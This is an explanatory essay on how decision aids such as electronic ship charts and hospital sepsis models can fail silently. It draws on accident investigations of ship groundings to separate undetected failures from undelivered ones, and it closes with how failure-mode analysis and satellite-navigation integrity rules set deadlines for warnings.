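# Making silent degradation of AI decision aids visible to the people relying on them

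## How a decision aid can fail without anyone noticing

A decision aid is software that gives a person advice, a score or a warning and leaves the decision to that person. For example, a hospital program scores each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and pages a nurse when the score is high. The nurse then decides whether to fetch a doctor. Electronic charts on ships and fraud checks in banks are also decision aids. People who work with such software for months come to depend on it, and they rarely have a second source to compare it with.

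Silent degradation is a decline in what a decision aid does for its users, without any sign they can see or hear. For example, if someone changes the code for a drug, a hospital alert that looks for the old code can stop firing while every screen looks the same as the day before. Many software faults produce an error message or a frozen page, but faults in learned models often don't. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a system can stay available and return technically valid responses while its predictions get worse, so a team that watches only uptime and error rates will miss the decline. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025), a study of seven focus groups with 37 practitioners, likewise describes systems that fail by making wrong decisions rather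 than by crashing.

The sepsis program sends a page when a patient's score exceeds the operating threshold, the score above which a model's output becomes a recommendation or an alert. With the threshold at 0.60, a score of 0.61 triggers a page but 0.59 does not. A distribution shift is a change in the cases a model receives compared with those its makers used to build or tune it. For example, the hospital might open a cancer ward, so that a model trained on general admissions starts to score patients weakened by chemotherapy. An outcome label is the truth about a case, established later, that someone can use to check the model's output. Here it would be the diagnosis that a doctor confirms two days after admission. Detection delay is the time between the start of a degradation and when someone able to act learns of it. If the model begins to miss cases on 1 March and the ward finds out on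 1 June, the delay is 92 days.

A small change in a decision aid's input data can make it fail unnoticed. Suppose the laboratory replaces a blood analyser and the new one reads slightly lower, so that septic patients who would have scored 0.65 now score 0.57. Some now fall below the alert threshold, and staff receive fewer pages even though nobody has changed the model or the threshold. Such changes can come from a failed data job inside the organisation or from a season or event outside it. According to Leest and colleagues, teams cannot tell from the source or size of a change whether anyone needs to intervene. Outcome labels would show whether accuracy has dropped, but teams often do not get them in time.

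### How an electronic chart warns a ship

Unnoticed failures of decision aids are well documented on ships, because government investigators publish detailed reports on groundings. The Electronic Chart Display and Information System (ECDIS) is the approved electronic chart that many ships use in place of paper. It takes the ship's position, heading and speed from other instruments and draws the ship on the chart. It also applies fixed rules, rather than a learned model, to the chart data and the crew's settings.

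The chart comes in separate files called cells, each compiled by a hydrographic office at a particular scale. OCIMF's *Recommendations on Usage of ECDIS and Preventing Incidents* (2020), guidance from an oil companies' shipping forum, lists six scale bands: overview, general, coastal, approach, harbour and berthing. The display changes cells as an officer zooms, which can change the picture in substance. *Report on the investigation of the grounding of Muros* (2017), from the UK's Marine Accident Investigation Branch, compares one planned track on two cells. The track crossed the 10 m depth line at 1:700,000, but at 1:90,000, on the more accurate cell, it ran more than two miles clear of the line. *Performance Standards for Electronic Chart Display and Information Systems (ECDIS)* (2022), from the IMO, the United Nations' shipping agency, call for every safety-contour alert to use the largest-scale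 data in the system, whatever the officer has on the screen. An alarm can therefore be based on a different cell from the one the officer is looking at.

The most important setting is the safety contour, the depth line that an ECDIS uses as the border between safe and unsafe water. The crew chooses it based on the ship's draught (how deep the hull reaches), the height of the tide, the clearance they want under the keel and other factors. The display draws the line thick and, in the simplest colour scheme, shades everything on the shallow side blue.

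That line has to exist in the chart, and charts hold only a few. NorthStandard's *ECDIS*, a ship insurer's briefing from 2024, traces the shortage to the first electronic charts, whose makers took most of their data from paper ones; the usual lines are at 2, 5, 10, 20, 30 and 50 m. A crew that enters 15 m on such a chart cannot have a 15 m line. If the system fell back to 10 m, it would show water between 10 and 15 m deep as safe to officers who have just decided that they need 15 m. If it moves to 20 m, it marks some usable water as unsafe, which reduces sea room and causes extra alarms but does not show water shallower than 15 m as safe. IMO requires the system to choose the deeper line and to indicate on the display that it has done so. The system uses the shallowest charted line that is at least as deep as the setting, so 15 m becomes 20 m and 6 m becomes 10 m. *Voyage Planning and Execution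 within Planned Navigation Corridors*, a 2024 notice from Australia's maritime safety authority (AMSA), gives the example of a chart with lines at 10 and 15 m, where an 11 m setting becomes 15 m.

The caution can cause needless alarms close to shore. A ship in a channel 17 m deep, with its crew's setting at 15 m, is on the unsafe side of a 20 m line and may set off alarms the whole way in. OCIMF describes two workarounds, and in both the crew first draws its own danger line by hand and sets it to trigger an alarm. The crew can then lower the safety contour to the next shallower charted line, which removes many needless alarms, but some isolated dangers between the two lines may no longer show. Or it can leave the deeper contour in place and accept the extra alarms. A newer chart data standard, S-100, may ease the problem. In The Motorship, Tom Mellor of the UK Hydrographic Office describes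 combining seabed data with tide levels to adjust the safety contour in real time.

Safety depth is a separate number that affects only what the officer sees. Soundings, the individual depth figures on the chart, appear in bold if they are equal to or shallower than the safety depth, but they don't trigger an alarm.

Most ECDIS warnings at sea come from the look-ahead zone, the area ahead of the ship that the system searches for dangers. Makers also call it a guard zone or watch vector. The crew typically sets it as an angle and a time or distance. At 12 knots, a ten-minute zone reaches two nautical miles ahead. The alarm sounds when the zone touches the safety contour. A long zone gives the crew more time to turn, but in confined water it keeps setting off the alarm for contours the ship will never cross, so NorthStandard suggests shortening it there. When MAIB had one model tested, the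 safety contour alarm worked only with the zone switched on. Four other makers' models behaved differently from one another, and some did not let the crew switch the zone off.

The cross-track limit is the distance the ship may stray from its planned route before an alarm sounds. Before the voyage, an automatic check looks for charted dangers within a corridor, which is set by a similar distance on either side of the route. AMSA warns crews who leave the corridor that the water outside it has not been checked. A corridor that is too narrow leaves out nearby dangers, and one that is too wide can give the officer too many alerts. OCIMF adds that the automatic check has sometimes missed hazards that officers then found by checking the route themselves.

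Some dangers appear on the screen without a sound. IMO distinguishes an alert, which uses sound, a visual signal or both to announce a condition that needs attention, from an indication, which only displays information. Approaching the safety contour and exceeding the cross-track limit both rank as alarms, the highest of the standard's three alert priorities. The crew can choose a weaker warning for a wreck or a rock, and NorthStandard notes that the default for such objects is normally a highlight on the screen. Some models also let the operator turn off the alarm sound, leaving only a visual signal that the crew will miss if nobody is looking at the screen.

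### Undetected and undelivered failures

Computer scientists have long classified failures by whether the system warns the user. Avizienis et al., in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), call a failure signaled when a mechanism in the system detects the loss of service and warns of it, and unsignaled otherwise. The detecting mechanism can also fail, either by raising a false alarm or by failing to warn of a real loss. A user who gets no warning can't tell whether the system lacks a detector or has one that failed, but the two problems have different remedies.

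In an undetected failure, no part of the system has registered a problem. Suppose the sepsis model flagged 80 of every 100 septic patients before the new blood analyser arrived and now flags 55. Each reading is within the instrument's normal range and each score is a valid number, so the logs contain no errors. A better-designed warning screen would not help the nurses, because the system has no warning to display. To detect the drop, someone has to collect the confirmed diagnoses, count how many of those patients the model flagged, and compare the result with last year's.

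In an undelivered failure, part of the system has detected a problem but the user has not been told. Suppose the connection to the laboratory breaks at two on a Saturday morning. Within a minute, a program on a server records the fault in a file that the IT department reads only on weekdays. The screen on the ward goes on showing a sepsis score for every patient, calculated from Friday's blood results. The remedy is to signal the problem to the nurse by showing the age of the blood results beside the score, and perhaps by leaving the score blank. Further study of the model's accuracy would not help, because the fault has already been recorded.

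Electronic charts can have both kinds of failure. If a crew enters 5 m as the safety contour for a ship drawing 8 m, the failure is undetected unless some part of the system compares the setting with the draught. If a ship heads for a charted shoal with the contour alarm active but its sound disconnected, the failure is undelivered, because the software has found the danger but shows it on a display that nobody is watching.

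A single failure can pass from one kind to the other, and the detection delay then has two parts. If the degradation starts at time *t*₀, some part of the system registers it at *t*₁, and someone able to act hears of it at *t*₂, the delay is (*t*₁ − *t*₀) + (*t*₂ − *t*₁). In the 92-day case, an analyst's count might have shown the drop on 20 May, after 80 days, and the finding might then have sat in a report for another 12. Measuring more often shortens only the first part of the delay.

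"Some part of the system" includes people, and any of three parties may hold the knowledge. The maker, who builds and updates the software, may hear of a defect from one customer while the others remain unaware of it. The deployer, the organisation that puts the aid into use, such as a hospital or shipping company, is likely to hold the local settings, server logs and outcome labels. The user sees the case itself, so a nurse who finds an obviously septic patient with a low score has evidence that the other two lack. Even within a deployer, the information is spread across teams and systems. Leest and colleagues report that practitioners investigating an alert must match error flags across systems by hand, contact the teams that supply the data and consult experts in the field.

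### Why silence passes for safety

When a warning is false, the officer checks the chart or looks out of the window, finds no danger, and learns something about how reliable the alarm is. A missing warning gives nobody a reason to check. The officer will notice it only if they already know about the danger from another source, in which case they hardly needed the warning.

Experience does not correct this, because dangers are rare. Suppose one night watch in a thousand brings a real danger, and a working alarm catches every danger and never sounds falsely. Over a thousand watches, the officer hears it once. If the alarm has failed, 999 of those watches still end well. Real systems raise many false alarms, so a failed alarm system should be easier to notice, but officers may welcome the silence. The cargo ship Muros ran aground off eastern England in 2016 with its alarm sound disabled and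 its look-ahead zone inactive. According to MAIB, its crew considered the absence of alarms beneficial.

It is reasonable to trust an instrument that gives no warning, since it is usually right. For MAIB and DMAIB's *Application and usability of ECDIS safety study* (2021), British and Danish accident investigators interviewed 155 users of ECDIS, the electronic chart system on ships, and observed voyages on 31 ships. The full text, DMAIB's *ECDIS application and usability*, concludes that users rely on the system because it is generally reliable and warns them when it loses the satellite position. Checking the position by other means seldom turns up a discrepancy, so some users regard the check as counterproductive. Only those who had encountered gaps in the chart data, or a disturbed satellite signal without any warning, fully understood why the check was useful. Interviews cannot show how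 often misplaced trust leads to harm, and these findings concern position rather than depth alarms, but in both cases the habit of trust comes from a long run of checks that found nothing.

An ECDIS may be silent because the water ahead is deep enough. It may also be silent because the look-ahead zone is too short, the safety contour is too shallow for the ship, or someone has disconnected the sound. The chart may also be wrong. OCIMF describes reefs that chart producers had each entered as a single danger point, so a ship could pass over one without the system identifying the threat. Users need to understand the settings to tell these causes apart, but most of the users British and Danish investigators interviewed found it difficult to explain features such as safety settings and alerts.

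One remedy is to show users when an alarm is off. Under the IMO's 2022 standard, an ECDIS should show a permanent indication for as long as the safety contour alarm is deselected, so that an officer can tell whether a silent alarm is off or just hasn't been triggered. Ships will get this slowly, because the standard becomes the minimum only for equipment installed from January 2029. Equipment installed from January 2026 until then can still follow a 2006 standard, and systems already on board by the end of 2025 can stay on the older rules.

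## How electronic charts failed quietly before ships ran aground

### A route across Haisborough Sand

Muros was carrying fertiliser from Teesport, in north-east England, to Rochefort in France when it ran aground on Haisborough Sand, a long bank off the Norfolk coast, at 0248 on 3 December 2016. The ship drew just over 6 m, but the middle of the bank is charted at well under 5 m, and the tide that night added only 1.2 m. Muros carried no paper charts, so its officers relied on ECDIS to plan and follow the route.

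MAIB traced the accident to a change of route three hours earlier. When the second officer came to take over the watch at 2350, the master asked her to send the ship through a different traffic scheme, which was shorter and more familiar to him. He left the bridge about twenty minutes later. On the ECDIS, she used the mouse to drag four of the route's waypoints, the positions where the ship is due to change course, to the west. This was an accepted shortcut that probably took a few minutes, but one leg of the new route ran straight over the bank.

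She looked along the route on the screen and judged it clear. When she saved the route, the system automatically searched it for charted dangers and listed more than 3,000, including the risk of grounding on Haisborough Sand. The search ran from the berth in Teesport to the berth in Rochefort, and she assumed that most of the warnings came from the approaches to the two ports. She closed the window. She knew how to check a single leg but didn't routinely do it, because so many of the dangers listed seemed trivial or irrelevant. The company's procedures required the master to approve every plan, but he never saw this one.

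At 0208 the officer on watch set the autopilot to a heading toward the north-west end of the bank. The ship crossed the 10 m line at about 0218. Two minutes later she noticed that the speed had fallen to 9.1 knots, from 10.1 at the turn, and thought it unusual because neither the wind nor the sea had changed. For the next 28 minutes the ship sailed on through water that the display, easily visible from her chair, shaded blue as unsafe. When the speed dropped below one knot, she called the master and told him she did not know why. Salvors took six days to free the ship, which was towed to Rotterdam with a damaged rudder.

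### Three faults behind one silent alarm

Investigators examined the ECDIS a week after the grounding. Someone had disabled the alarm sound through software that normally only service engineers open. MAIB could not establish who had done it or when, and nobody had reported the missing sound as a defect. The look-ahead zone had reasonable dimensions, 40° wide and ten minutes long, but the box that activates it was unticked. That box was on a page locked by a password that the deck officers reportedly did not know, so the second officer could not have switched the zone on that night.

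A working ten-minute zone would have reached the 10 m line about ten minutes before the ship did and set off the alarm at roughly 0208, some 40 minutes before the grounding.

However, restoring the sound and the zone would not have been enough. MAIB entered a similar route into an ECDIS of the same model at a training centre and varied the settings. The contour alarm went off only if the safety depth was equal to or deeper than the safety contour. An officer would have little reason to think that safety depth, a display setting, could block an alarm. On Muros the safety depth was 7 m and the safety contour 8.5 m. An officer could hear the contour alarm on this model only if three conditions held together:

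sound on **and** look-ahead zone active **and** safety depth ≥ safety contour

On Muros, none of the three conditions was met. If a technician had repaired the sound, the buzzer would have passed a test, but the contour alarm would still have stayed silent. Activating the zone as well would have changed nothing, because the safety depth (7) was less than the safety contour (8.5). The maker's manual tells users not to set the safety depth below the safety contour, but the system accepted these values. Some other makes that MAIB tried rejected such a combination, and one took a single value for both.

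The cross-track alarm was on, with a limit of half a mile, but it could not help because the planned route itself crossed the bank.

### A false warning at one bank and a true one at the next

The second officer's visual check of the new route failed for reasons largely unrelated to alarms. She scrolled along the route from south to north with the display zoomed out, so the ECDIS used a 1:700,000 chart cell. Near Cross Sand, a bank south of Haisborough Sand, the track appeared to run very close to shallow water. When she zoomed in, the ECDIS switched to the more accurate 1:90,000 cell, which showed the track well clear of it, by more than two miles in MAIB's simulation.

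Up to this point she had done the right thing. She had seen a sign of danger, checked it against better data and found it false.

She then zoomed out again and moved north. At Haisborough Sand the track looked about as close to the shallows as it had at Cross Sand. She assumed the real margin would be similar too, and this time she did not zoom in. The small-scale cell had misplaced the danger at Cross Sand, but it was broadly right at Haisborough Sand, where the track crossed the bank.

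Two nautical miles take up about 5 mm on a chart at 1:700,000 and about 41 mm at 1:90,000. A depth line drawn a few millimetres out of place on the smaller-scale chart is therefore miles out of position at sea. The error depends on how the line was simplified at each spot, so an officer couldn't learn it once and subtract it. The display would have indicated the change of cell when she zoomed, but according to MAIB, she either didn't see this or didn't recognise what it meant.

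### Kaami and the audit that missed its settings

The cargo ship Kaami struck a charted shoal, Sgeir Graidach, off the west coast of Scotland at 0141 on 23 March 2020. A helicopter rescued the crew, and the insurers accepted the ship as a total loss. MAIB's *Grounding of the general cargo vessel Kaami* (2021) describes a chart system in which almost every safeguard was off or wrong.

Kaami's deepest draught on departure was 5.40 m, but its safety contour was set to 5 m, so the display could show water as safe even where the charted depth was less than the ship's draught. Nobody had changed the contour since the crew joined a month earlier. All the alarm buzzers were set to zero volume. The system had two look-ahead zones, a corridor that responds to the safety contour and a cone that responds to isolated dangers such as single rocks. Dimensions had been entered for both zones, but neither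 was active.

The contour alarm failed to trigger because the corridor was inactive. MAIB calculated that with the corridor active, the alarm would have triggered three minutes before the ship reached the contour, even with the contour wrongly set at 5 m. At 10.6 knots, that is about half a mile. The alarm would have appeared only on the screen, because the buzzers were set to zero. A deeper contour would normally lie further from the shoal and give more time.

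After the accident, MAIB ran the automatic route check on Kaami's plan, and it returned 479 errors. For the leg on which the ship grounded, it returned 15, which an officer could read in a minute or two. They included two isolated dangers and the crossing of the safety contour. Investigators could not tell from the ECDIS whether the crew had run the check before sailing, although they concluded that the master had not. According to hydrographic guidance that MAIB quotes, the check uses the largest-scale data in the system, as the contour alarm does, so its list can be more accurate than the chart the officer sees on the screen.

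The shipping company audited Kaami about a month before the grounding. Its audit list included voyage planning and ECDIS use, and the auditor found no discrepancies. His checklist named no specific ECDIS functions, and he did not check the safety contour or whether the look-ahead zone was active. He had been a master on similar ships but had never sailed with ECDIS as the main chart or taken a course on it. In 2016 the company had written to its fleet about poor safety depth settings and off-course alarms, but it did not add these points to its audits, and Kaami's two officers joined later.

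Six minutes before the grounding, someone on a fishing boat radioed that Kaami was heading into shoal water. The chief officer thanked the caller and replied that he would alter course in a few minutes. He then made the planned 10° turn, which took the ship onto the shoal. MAIB believes he trusted the master's route and thought the warning referred to islands seven miles ahead. He had slept for about three hours before the watch.

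### Three earlier groundings

MAIB had described most of these faults before. *CFL Performer* ran onto Haisborough Sand in 2008, eight years before Muros, after its officers had also quickly redrawn a route. According to MAIB's *Report on the investigation of the grounding of CFL Performer* (2008), the master wanted to reach the pilot station an hour earlier, and he and the chief officer made the new plan in about five minutes. The system showed the route's name in red because the route crossed the safety contour or other dangers, but they could still use it. Nobody had set a look-ahead zone, and none of the officers knew how. When the master felt unusual vibrations and telephoned the bridge, the second officer looked at the ECDIS and told him there was no cause for concern. The second officer saw the shallow water only after changing the display scale from 1:100,000 to 1:50,000, when the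 ship was already aground.

CSL Thames had an active zone, and its alarm did trigger. In MAIB's *Grounding of CSL Thames in the Sound of Mull* (2012), the third officer turned to avoid other vessels and kept his eyes on them and on the radar. At about 1018 the ECDIS displayed its grounding alarm on a screen to his right. It made no sound, because the unit was not connected to a loudspeaker or buzzer, and the ship grounded at 1025. The safety contour was also too shallow. A moving ship sinks slightly in shallow water, an effect called squat, which MAIB estimated at 0.9 m. With a draught of 10.63 m and a tide of 1.4 m, the ship would touch bottom at a charted depth of

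10.63 + 0.9 − 1.4 = 10.13 m

so it would ground before it crossed its own 10 m safety contour. The alarm came early enough only because the zone searched ten minutes ahead. Somebody had disconnected the ECDIS from the bridge alarm system at an unknown time. The Nautical Institute's *Improper bridge procedures and ECDIS use caused grounding*, an account whose details match this accident, adds that neither the current crew nor earlier ones knew about the disconnection.

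The tanker Ovit grounded on the Varne Bank in the Dover Strait in 2013. It drew 7.9 m, but its safety contour was set to 30 m, the manufacturer's default. MAIB's *Report on the investigation of the grounding of Ovit* (2014) gives the company's formula as draught plus squat, multiplied by 1.5. The result, (7.9 + 1) × 1.5 = 13.35 m, would have led the ECDIS to use the 20 m contour. The ship had already crossed the 30 m contour once that night without harm, and MAIB thought the crew probably ignored such crossings often. A safety contour can thus be too deep to be useful, as well as too shallow. The cross-track limit was zero, so any deviation exceeded it, and the log recorded numerous cross-track alarms.

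Ovit had the same model of ECDIS as Muros. The top of its route-check page showed that the route was unsafe, but lower down were the words "no alarms", which referred to the system's input data. When investigators showed them this page, the officers took those words to mean that the route had no hazards. An option for highlighting dangers was set to "never", and MAIB was almost certain that this had stopped the mandatory contour alarm. In 2014 it recommended that the maker ensure the alarm worked as the international standard requires. Two years later Muros ran aground with the same option set to "never", although on Muros the inactive zone and the safety depth were enough to block the alarm.

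| | CFL Performer, 2008 | CSL Thames, 2011 | Ovit, 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Setting** | 30 m contour (reported) for a draught of about 6 m; no look-ahead zone | 10 m contour for a draught of 10.63 m; look-ahead zone active | 30 m contour for a draught of 7.9 m; cross-track limit of zero |
| **Alarm** | Contour alarm never triggered on the voyage | Alarm on screen about seven minutes before grounding; no sound | No contour alarm; a grounding alert on screen; sound output never configured or later altered |
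| **Scale** | Display at 1:100,000; shallows much clearer at 1:50,000 | No scale error reported | Chart at 1:350,000 in use; one at 1:45,000 on board |
| **Who could have known** | Officers, from the red route name; managers, who had arranged training only for the first crew | Officers, if they had asked why the ECDIS never made a sound; whoever disconnected it | Officers, who knew that the sound was dead and did not report it; an inspector who came aboard ten days earlier |

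People ashore could also have prevented Ovit's grounding. Dover Coastguard had an alarm zone around the Varne Bank, and the alarm sounded 23 minutes before the ship grounded. The operator, an unsupervised trainee, was talking to another ship by radio. The trainee chose "authorise", which cancelled the alarm, and went back to the radio call. The other option, "acknowledge", would have let the alarm sound again when the ship entered the zone.

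### An alarm that sounded

The July 2021 grounding of the cargo ship BBC Marmara, in the same Scottish waters as Kaami's, is an exception to this pattern. MAIB's *Grounding of the general cargo vessel BBC Marmara* (2023) reports that the ECDIS had working sound and an active look-ahead zone. The cross-track alarm went off at 0214, after the ship had missed a turn, and sounded 15 times before the course changed. The look-ahead alarm sounded at 0330, two minutes before the ship hit an island at 11.2 knots.

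The officer of the watch had been drinking and was asleep, and the bridge microphones had picked up snoring since 0248. He had no lookout with him, although the deck log recorded one. The bridge watch alarm, which sounds if nobody presses a reset button at set intervals, was disabled. An alarm zone that the coastguard had drawn after Kaami's grounding did trigger an alarm. An officer ashore acknowledged it at 0237, saw that the ship was converging with the recommended route, and took no action.

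The ECDIS on BBC Marmara detected the danger and sounded an alarm, but the arrangements for keeping somebody awake to hear it had failed quietly. Even an alert officer would have had little room to react, since the ship covered less than 0.4 of a mile between the look-ahead alarm and the impact.

### Which failures were undetected and which undelivered

The problems with the ECDIS settings on Muros, Kaami, CFL Performer and CSL Thames went undetected, and a louder alarm would not have helped in any of these cases. On Muros, Kaami and CFL Performer, the look-ahead zone was inactive, so the software was not searching the water ahead for the safety contour and had no approaching danger to report. Nothing in the system treated the missing search as a fault. On Kaami and CSL Thames, the safety contour was unsuitable. Each crew knew the ship's draught and each ECDIS held the contour value, but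 nobody compared the two. On Muros, the safety depth also did not match the safety contour, even though the manual had a rule against this.

The clearest case of a warning not getting through was on CSL Thames, where the software detected the danger and displayed it for seven minutes while the officer was looking elsewhere. The coastguard alarm for Ovit also failed to get through, reaching a trainee ashore but never the ship. On Muros, the route check had identified Haisborough Sand as a danger on the new route by about 0025, but the officers didn't understand where they were until nearly two and a half hours later, after the ship had grounded. A more sensitive check would have lengthened the list of 3,000 warnings and might have made matters worse.

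The same physical fault can be undetected or undelivered, depending on who knows about it. On CSL Thames, nobody aboard appears to have realised that the alarm sound was missing, so the fault was undetected. An inspection of the loudspeaker would have found it. On Ovit, the officers knew that the sound did not work and sailed that way for a considerable time, but they did not use the company's well-established procedure for reporting defects. The fault was undelivered because the company, which could have sent an engineer, did not know about it.

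Most of these ships had both kinds of failure, so fixing only one could make the system seem repaired when it wasn't. Turning up the buzzers on Kaami would have left the look-ahead zone off. If the crew had activated the zone but left the buzzers at zero, the warning would have appeared silently on the screen of a tired officer who misread the other evidence of danger in front of him.

### What accident reports cannot show

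MAIB investigated the groundings of Muros, Kaami, CFL Performer, CSL Thames and Ovit, all of which had at least one safeguard off or badly set. It did not count the voyages on which crews used the same settings and arrived safely, so nobody can work out how much the settings raise the risk. Suppose that nine ships in ten sail with such a fault and that it makes no difference to the chance of grounding. The probability that five randomly chosen groundings would all involve one is then 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent, so the pattern would be very weak evidence that the settings matter. If only one ship in ten sailed that way, the probability would be 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000, and the pattern would be hard to explain by chance.

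The true proportion is unknown, but signs suggest it is not small. After the Muros grounding, MAIB said that switching off automatic functions was potentially widespread, and the company that ran the ferry Commodore Clipper had allowed silent alarms across its whole fleet. The five cases are not a random sample. MAIB listed several of them together in later reports because they resembled one another, so the set would show a common pattern even if the wider fleet did not.

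Every grounding also had other causes. On Muros, the second officer was at the lowest point of the daily alertness cycle and may have dozed off. Kaami had only two officers sharing the watches, and the one who should have planned the voyage had been busy with cargo. On Ovit, a newly qualified third officer planned the route without supervision. All these ships except CSL Thames were following plans that led straight over a shoal. A proper check should have caught that error hours earlier, and a working alarm would have been a last defence against it.

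Ships have also grounded on the same bank with no evidence of such a fault. Douwent hit Haisborough Sand in February 2013 while its crew were using a paper chart. According to MAIB's *Grounding of general cargo vessel Douwent on Haisborough Sand off Norfolk, England* (2014), the officer was alone on the bridge and had probably fallen asleep. The gas carrier Navigator Scorpio grounded there in January 2014, and MAIB's *Grounding of liquefied gas carrier Navigator Scorpio* (2014) points to a distracted officer and an incomplete plan.

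Whether a working alarm would have saved any particular ship is a matter of judgement. The master of CSL Thames had turned up the music on the bridge, and MAIB accepted that the third officer might not have heard an alarm over it. Kaami's chief officer received a spoken warning in time to turn but misunderstood it. An alarm would more likely have saved Muros, because the zone could have given about 40 minutes' notice and the officer was awake enough to adjust the autopilot at 0208.

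The records have gaps too. Someone had deleted the plan that CFL Performer was following, and a later system reset erased the voyage log. Neither MAIB nor the maker could recover Ovit's track for the days around the accident. The ECDIS on Muros crashed during the tow to Rotterdam and lost part of its history. Investigators filled these gaps with position broadcasts, simulations and the crew's accounts, which are better evidence of where a ship went than of what an officer noticed on a screen.

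The findings about how the equipment behaved are much firmer, because they don't depend on how many ships were involved. An ECDIS like the one on Muros, with the same settings, would give no contour alarm on a safe voyage either.

### How far the comparison with learned models goes

The comparison holds best for settings and for the delivery of warnings, because neither depends on how the software reaches its result. A hospital that sets its sepsis model's alert threshold too high gets fewer pages, much as a crew that sets too shallow a contour gets later alarms or none. A disconnected pager is as silent as the ECDIS on CSL Thames, whether a fixed rule or a neural network generates the alerts. The Muros case also applies in part. An officer checked one warning, found it false and discounted the next similar one, and a nurse could do the same with alerts.

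The comparison holds less well for testing. An ECDIS applies known rules, so MAIB could enter a route and some settings into another unit of the same model, change one value at a time and find out exactly what blocked the alarm. Engineers can also replay a single patient's data through a learned model and get a score, but they can't tell from that score whether the model has got worse. The model already missed some septic patients before any decline, and any one missed patient could have been among them. To detect a decline, the engineers need many cases with confirmed diagnoses.

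The two failures also differ in when someone could have detected them. Kaami's contour was wrong before the ship left port, and anyone who compared 5 with 5.40 could have seen it. When a new blood analyser makes a sepsis score too low, the score looks like any other, and nobody can tell it is wrong until the diagnosis arrives.

The comparison fails for gradual decline. On these ships, people had chosen, locked, disconnected or never configured something, and correcting it would have restored the function. A learned model can lose accuracy because the patients have changed, even if every setting stays as its makers left it, so checking the configuration will not find the failure. Harm is also harder to recognise. Ovit's officer took 19 minutes to realise that his ship was aground, but investigators could then work backwards from a known time and place. A septic patient whom the model missed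 may look like any other patient who got worse overnight, and the hospital may never connect the case with the software.

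## Deciding which failures must be signalled, and how soon

Users of a decision aid should know when it fails, but nobody can test whether that aim has been met without a definition of failure, a list of the users who must be told, and a deadline. Without a deadline, a warning that arrives three months after the failure would still count as a success. Before engineers can build a detector for the slow decline of a sepsis model, somebody has to decide how much decline matters and how soon the ward needs to know. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) similarly ask that any claim that an AI system is reliable define failure, state the operating conditions it covers, and include documented evidence.

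### Listing the failures

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) is a method for finding failures on paper before they happen. Engineers list the parts of a system, work out how each can fail, and trace how that failure would affect the whole system. The worksheet in *MIL-STD-1629A*, a 1980 US Department of Defense standard, has a column for how the operator would find out about each failure. The analyst enters a warning device, an automatic sensor, some other indication or "none". Each failure also gets a severity category, from I (may cause death or the loss of a ship or aircraft) to IV (causes only unscheduled repairs).

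A short version for the hospital sepsis program might look like this:

| Part | How it can fail | What the nurse sees | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server | Crashes | A blank screen | The blank screen |
| Laboratory link | Breaks, so old blood results stay in use | A score for every patient, as usual | The age of the results, shown beside the score |
| Blood analyser | Replacement reads slightly lower | Fewer pages | The same samples run through both machines |
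| Model | New cancer ward brings unfamiliar patients | Plausible scores, some too low | Confirmed diagnoses compared with alerts, ward by ward |
| Alert threshold | Update resets it from 0.60 to 0.70 | Fewer pages | A daily comparison with the approved value |
| Paging service | Stops sending | No pages | A test page each shift that a nurse must answer |
| Weekly accuracy check | Stops running | Nothing unusual | A report that must arrive even when the result is good |

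Only the server crash would be obvious to a nurse. The other failures would look like a normal day or a quiet week. The DoD calls a failure undetectable if no method makes the operator aware of it. By that definition, a fault recorded in a log that nobody on the ward reads is undetectable, so the column also includes failures that are detected but never reported to staff.

The last row shows why the analysis must also cover combinations of failures. If the weekly check stops running, no patient is harmed that day. But DoD requires analysts who find an undetectable failure to work out the effect of a second failure on top of it. Here, a new analyser could lower the scores for months with no check running to catch it. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) makes the same point about robots' monitors, which can fail through stale information, wrong thresholds or incomplete coverage,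 and calls for designers to specify what happens when they do.

The list needs updating whenever the system changes. In 1995, the passenger ship Royal Majesty ran aground after its bridge system had silently stopped using satellites to determine the ship's position. *Safety Recommendation* (1997), from the NTSB, the US accident investigator, concluded that a failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) would probably have revealed the system's shortcomings, and called for a new one whenever equipment changes.

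DoD's standard excludes software, and the method is hard to apply to a learned model because nobody can divide it into components with known faults. Mercolli, Rominger and Shi (2024), in *Towards quality management of artificial intelligence systems for medical applications*, avoid this problem by treating the model, which in their example finds tumours in scans, as one step in a clinical workflow. They score each failure from 1 to 10 for occurrence, severity and difficulty of detection, and multiply the three. A hardware failure gets 1 × 5 × 1 = 5, while a faulty prediction from a model that isn't robust gets 3 × 8 × 10 = 240. They chose those values on the assumption that the clinic knows nothing about the model's robustness, which is partly why the second score is so high.

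These scores help a team decide what to look at first, but they make poor requirements. A rare, catastrophic and hidden failure scores 100 (1 × 10 × 10), and so does a constant, moderate one that staff usually notice (10 × 5 × 2). The scores also set no deadline for noticing a failure. Detectability measures only how likely someone is to notice, so a clinic that always notices after three months could give itself the best detectability rating.

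### How satellite navigation sets a deadline

An aircraft descending through cloud may depend on a satellite position, and the pilot can't see that the position is wrong. In Europe, a system called EGNOS checks GPS signals from ground stations and sends aircraft corrections and warnings. EUSPA's *EGNOS Safety of Life (SoL) Service Definition Document* (2023), from the EU's space agency, defines integrity as the trust a user can place in the information, including the system's ability to give timely warnings. A requirement for it has three main quantities:

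- The alert limit is the largest position error allowed without an alert.
- The time to alert is the longest time allowed between the system going out of tolerance and the user's equipment giving the alert.
- The integrity risk is the probability that the error exceeds the alert limit and the user gets no warning within the time to alert.

International civil aviation rules set an alert limit of 40 m horizontally and 50 m vertically for APV-I, a type of approach with vertical guidance. The time to alert is 10 seconds, and the permitted integrity risk is 2 × 10⁻⁷ (one in five million) per approach.

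The error limit and the time allowed for a warning depend on what the pilot is doing. Over an ocean, the horizontal limit is 7.4 km and the warning can take up to five minutes. On a Category I precision approach, the vertical limit is 10 to 35 m and the warning must come within six seconds. A hospital could likewise allow far more time to warn staff about a failure in a program that predicts next month's bed use than in one that predicts sepsis tonight.

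The receiver cannot measure its true error, so it calculates a protection level, a distance that should contain the error with very high probability. If the protection level exceeds the alert limit, the equipment warns the pilot that it is unavailable. This warning does not require evidence that the position is wrong, and the position may still be accurate.

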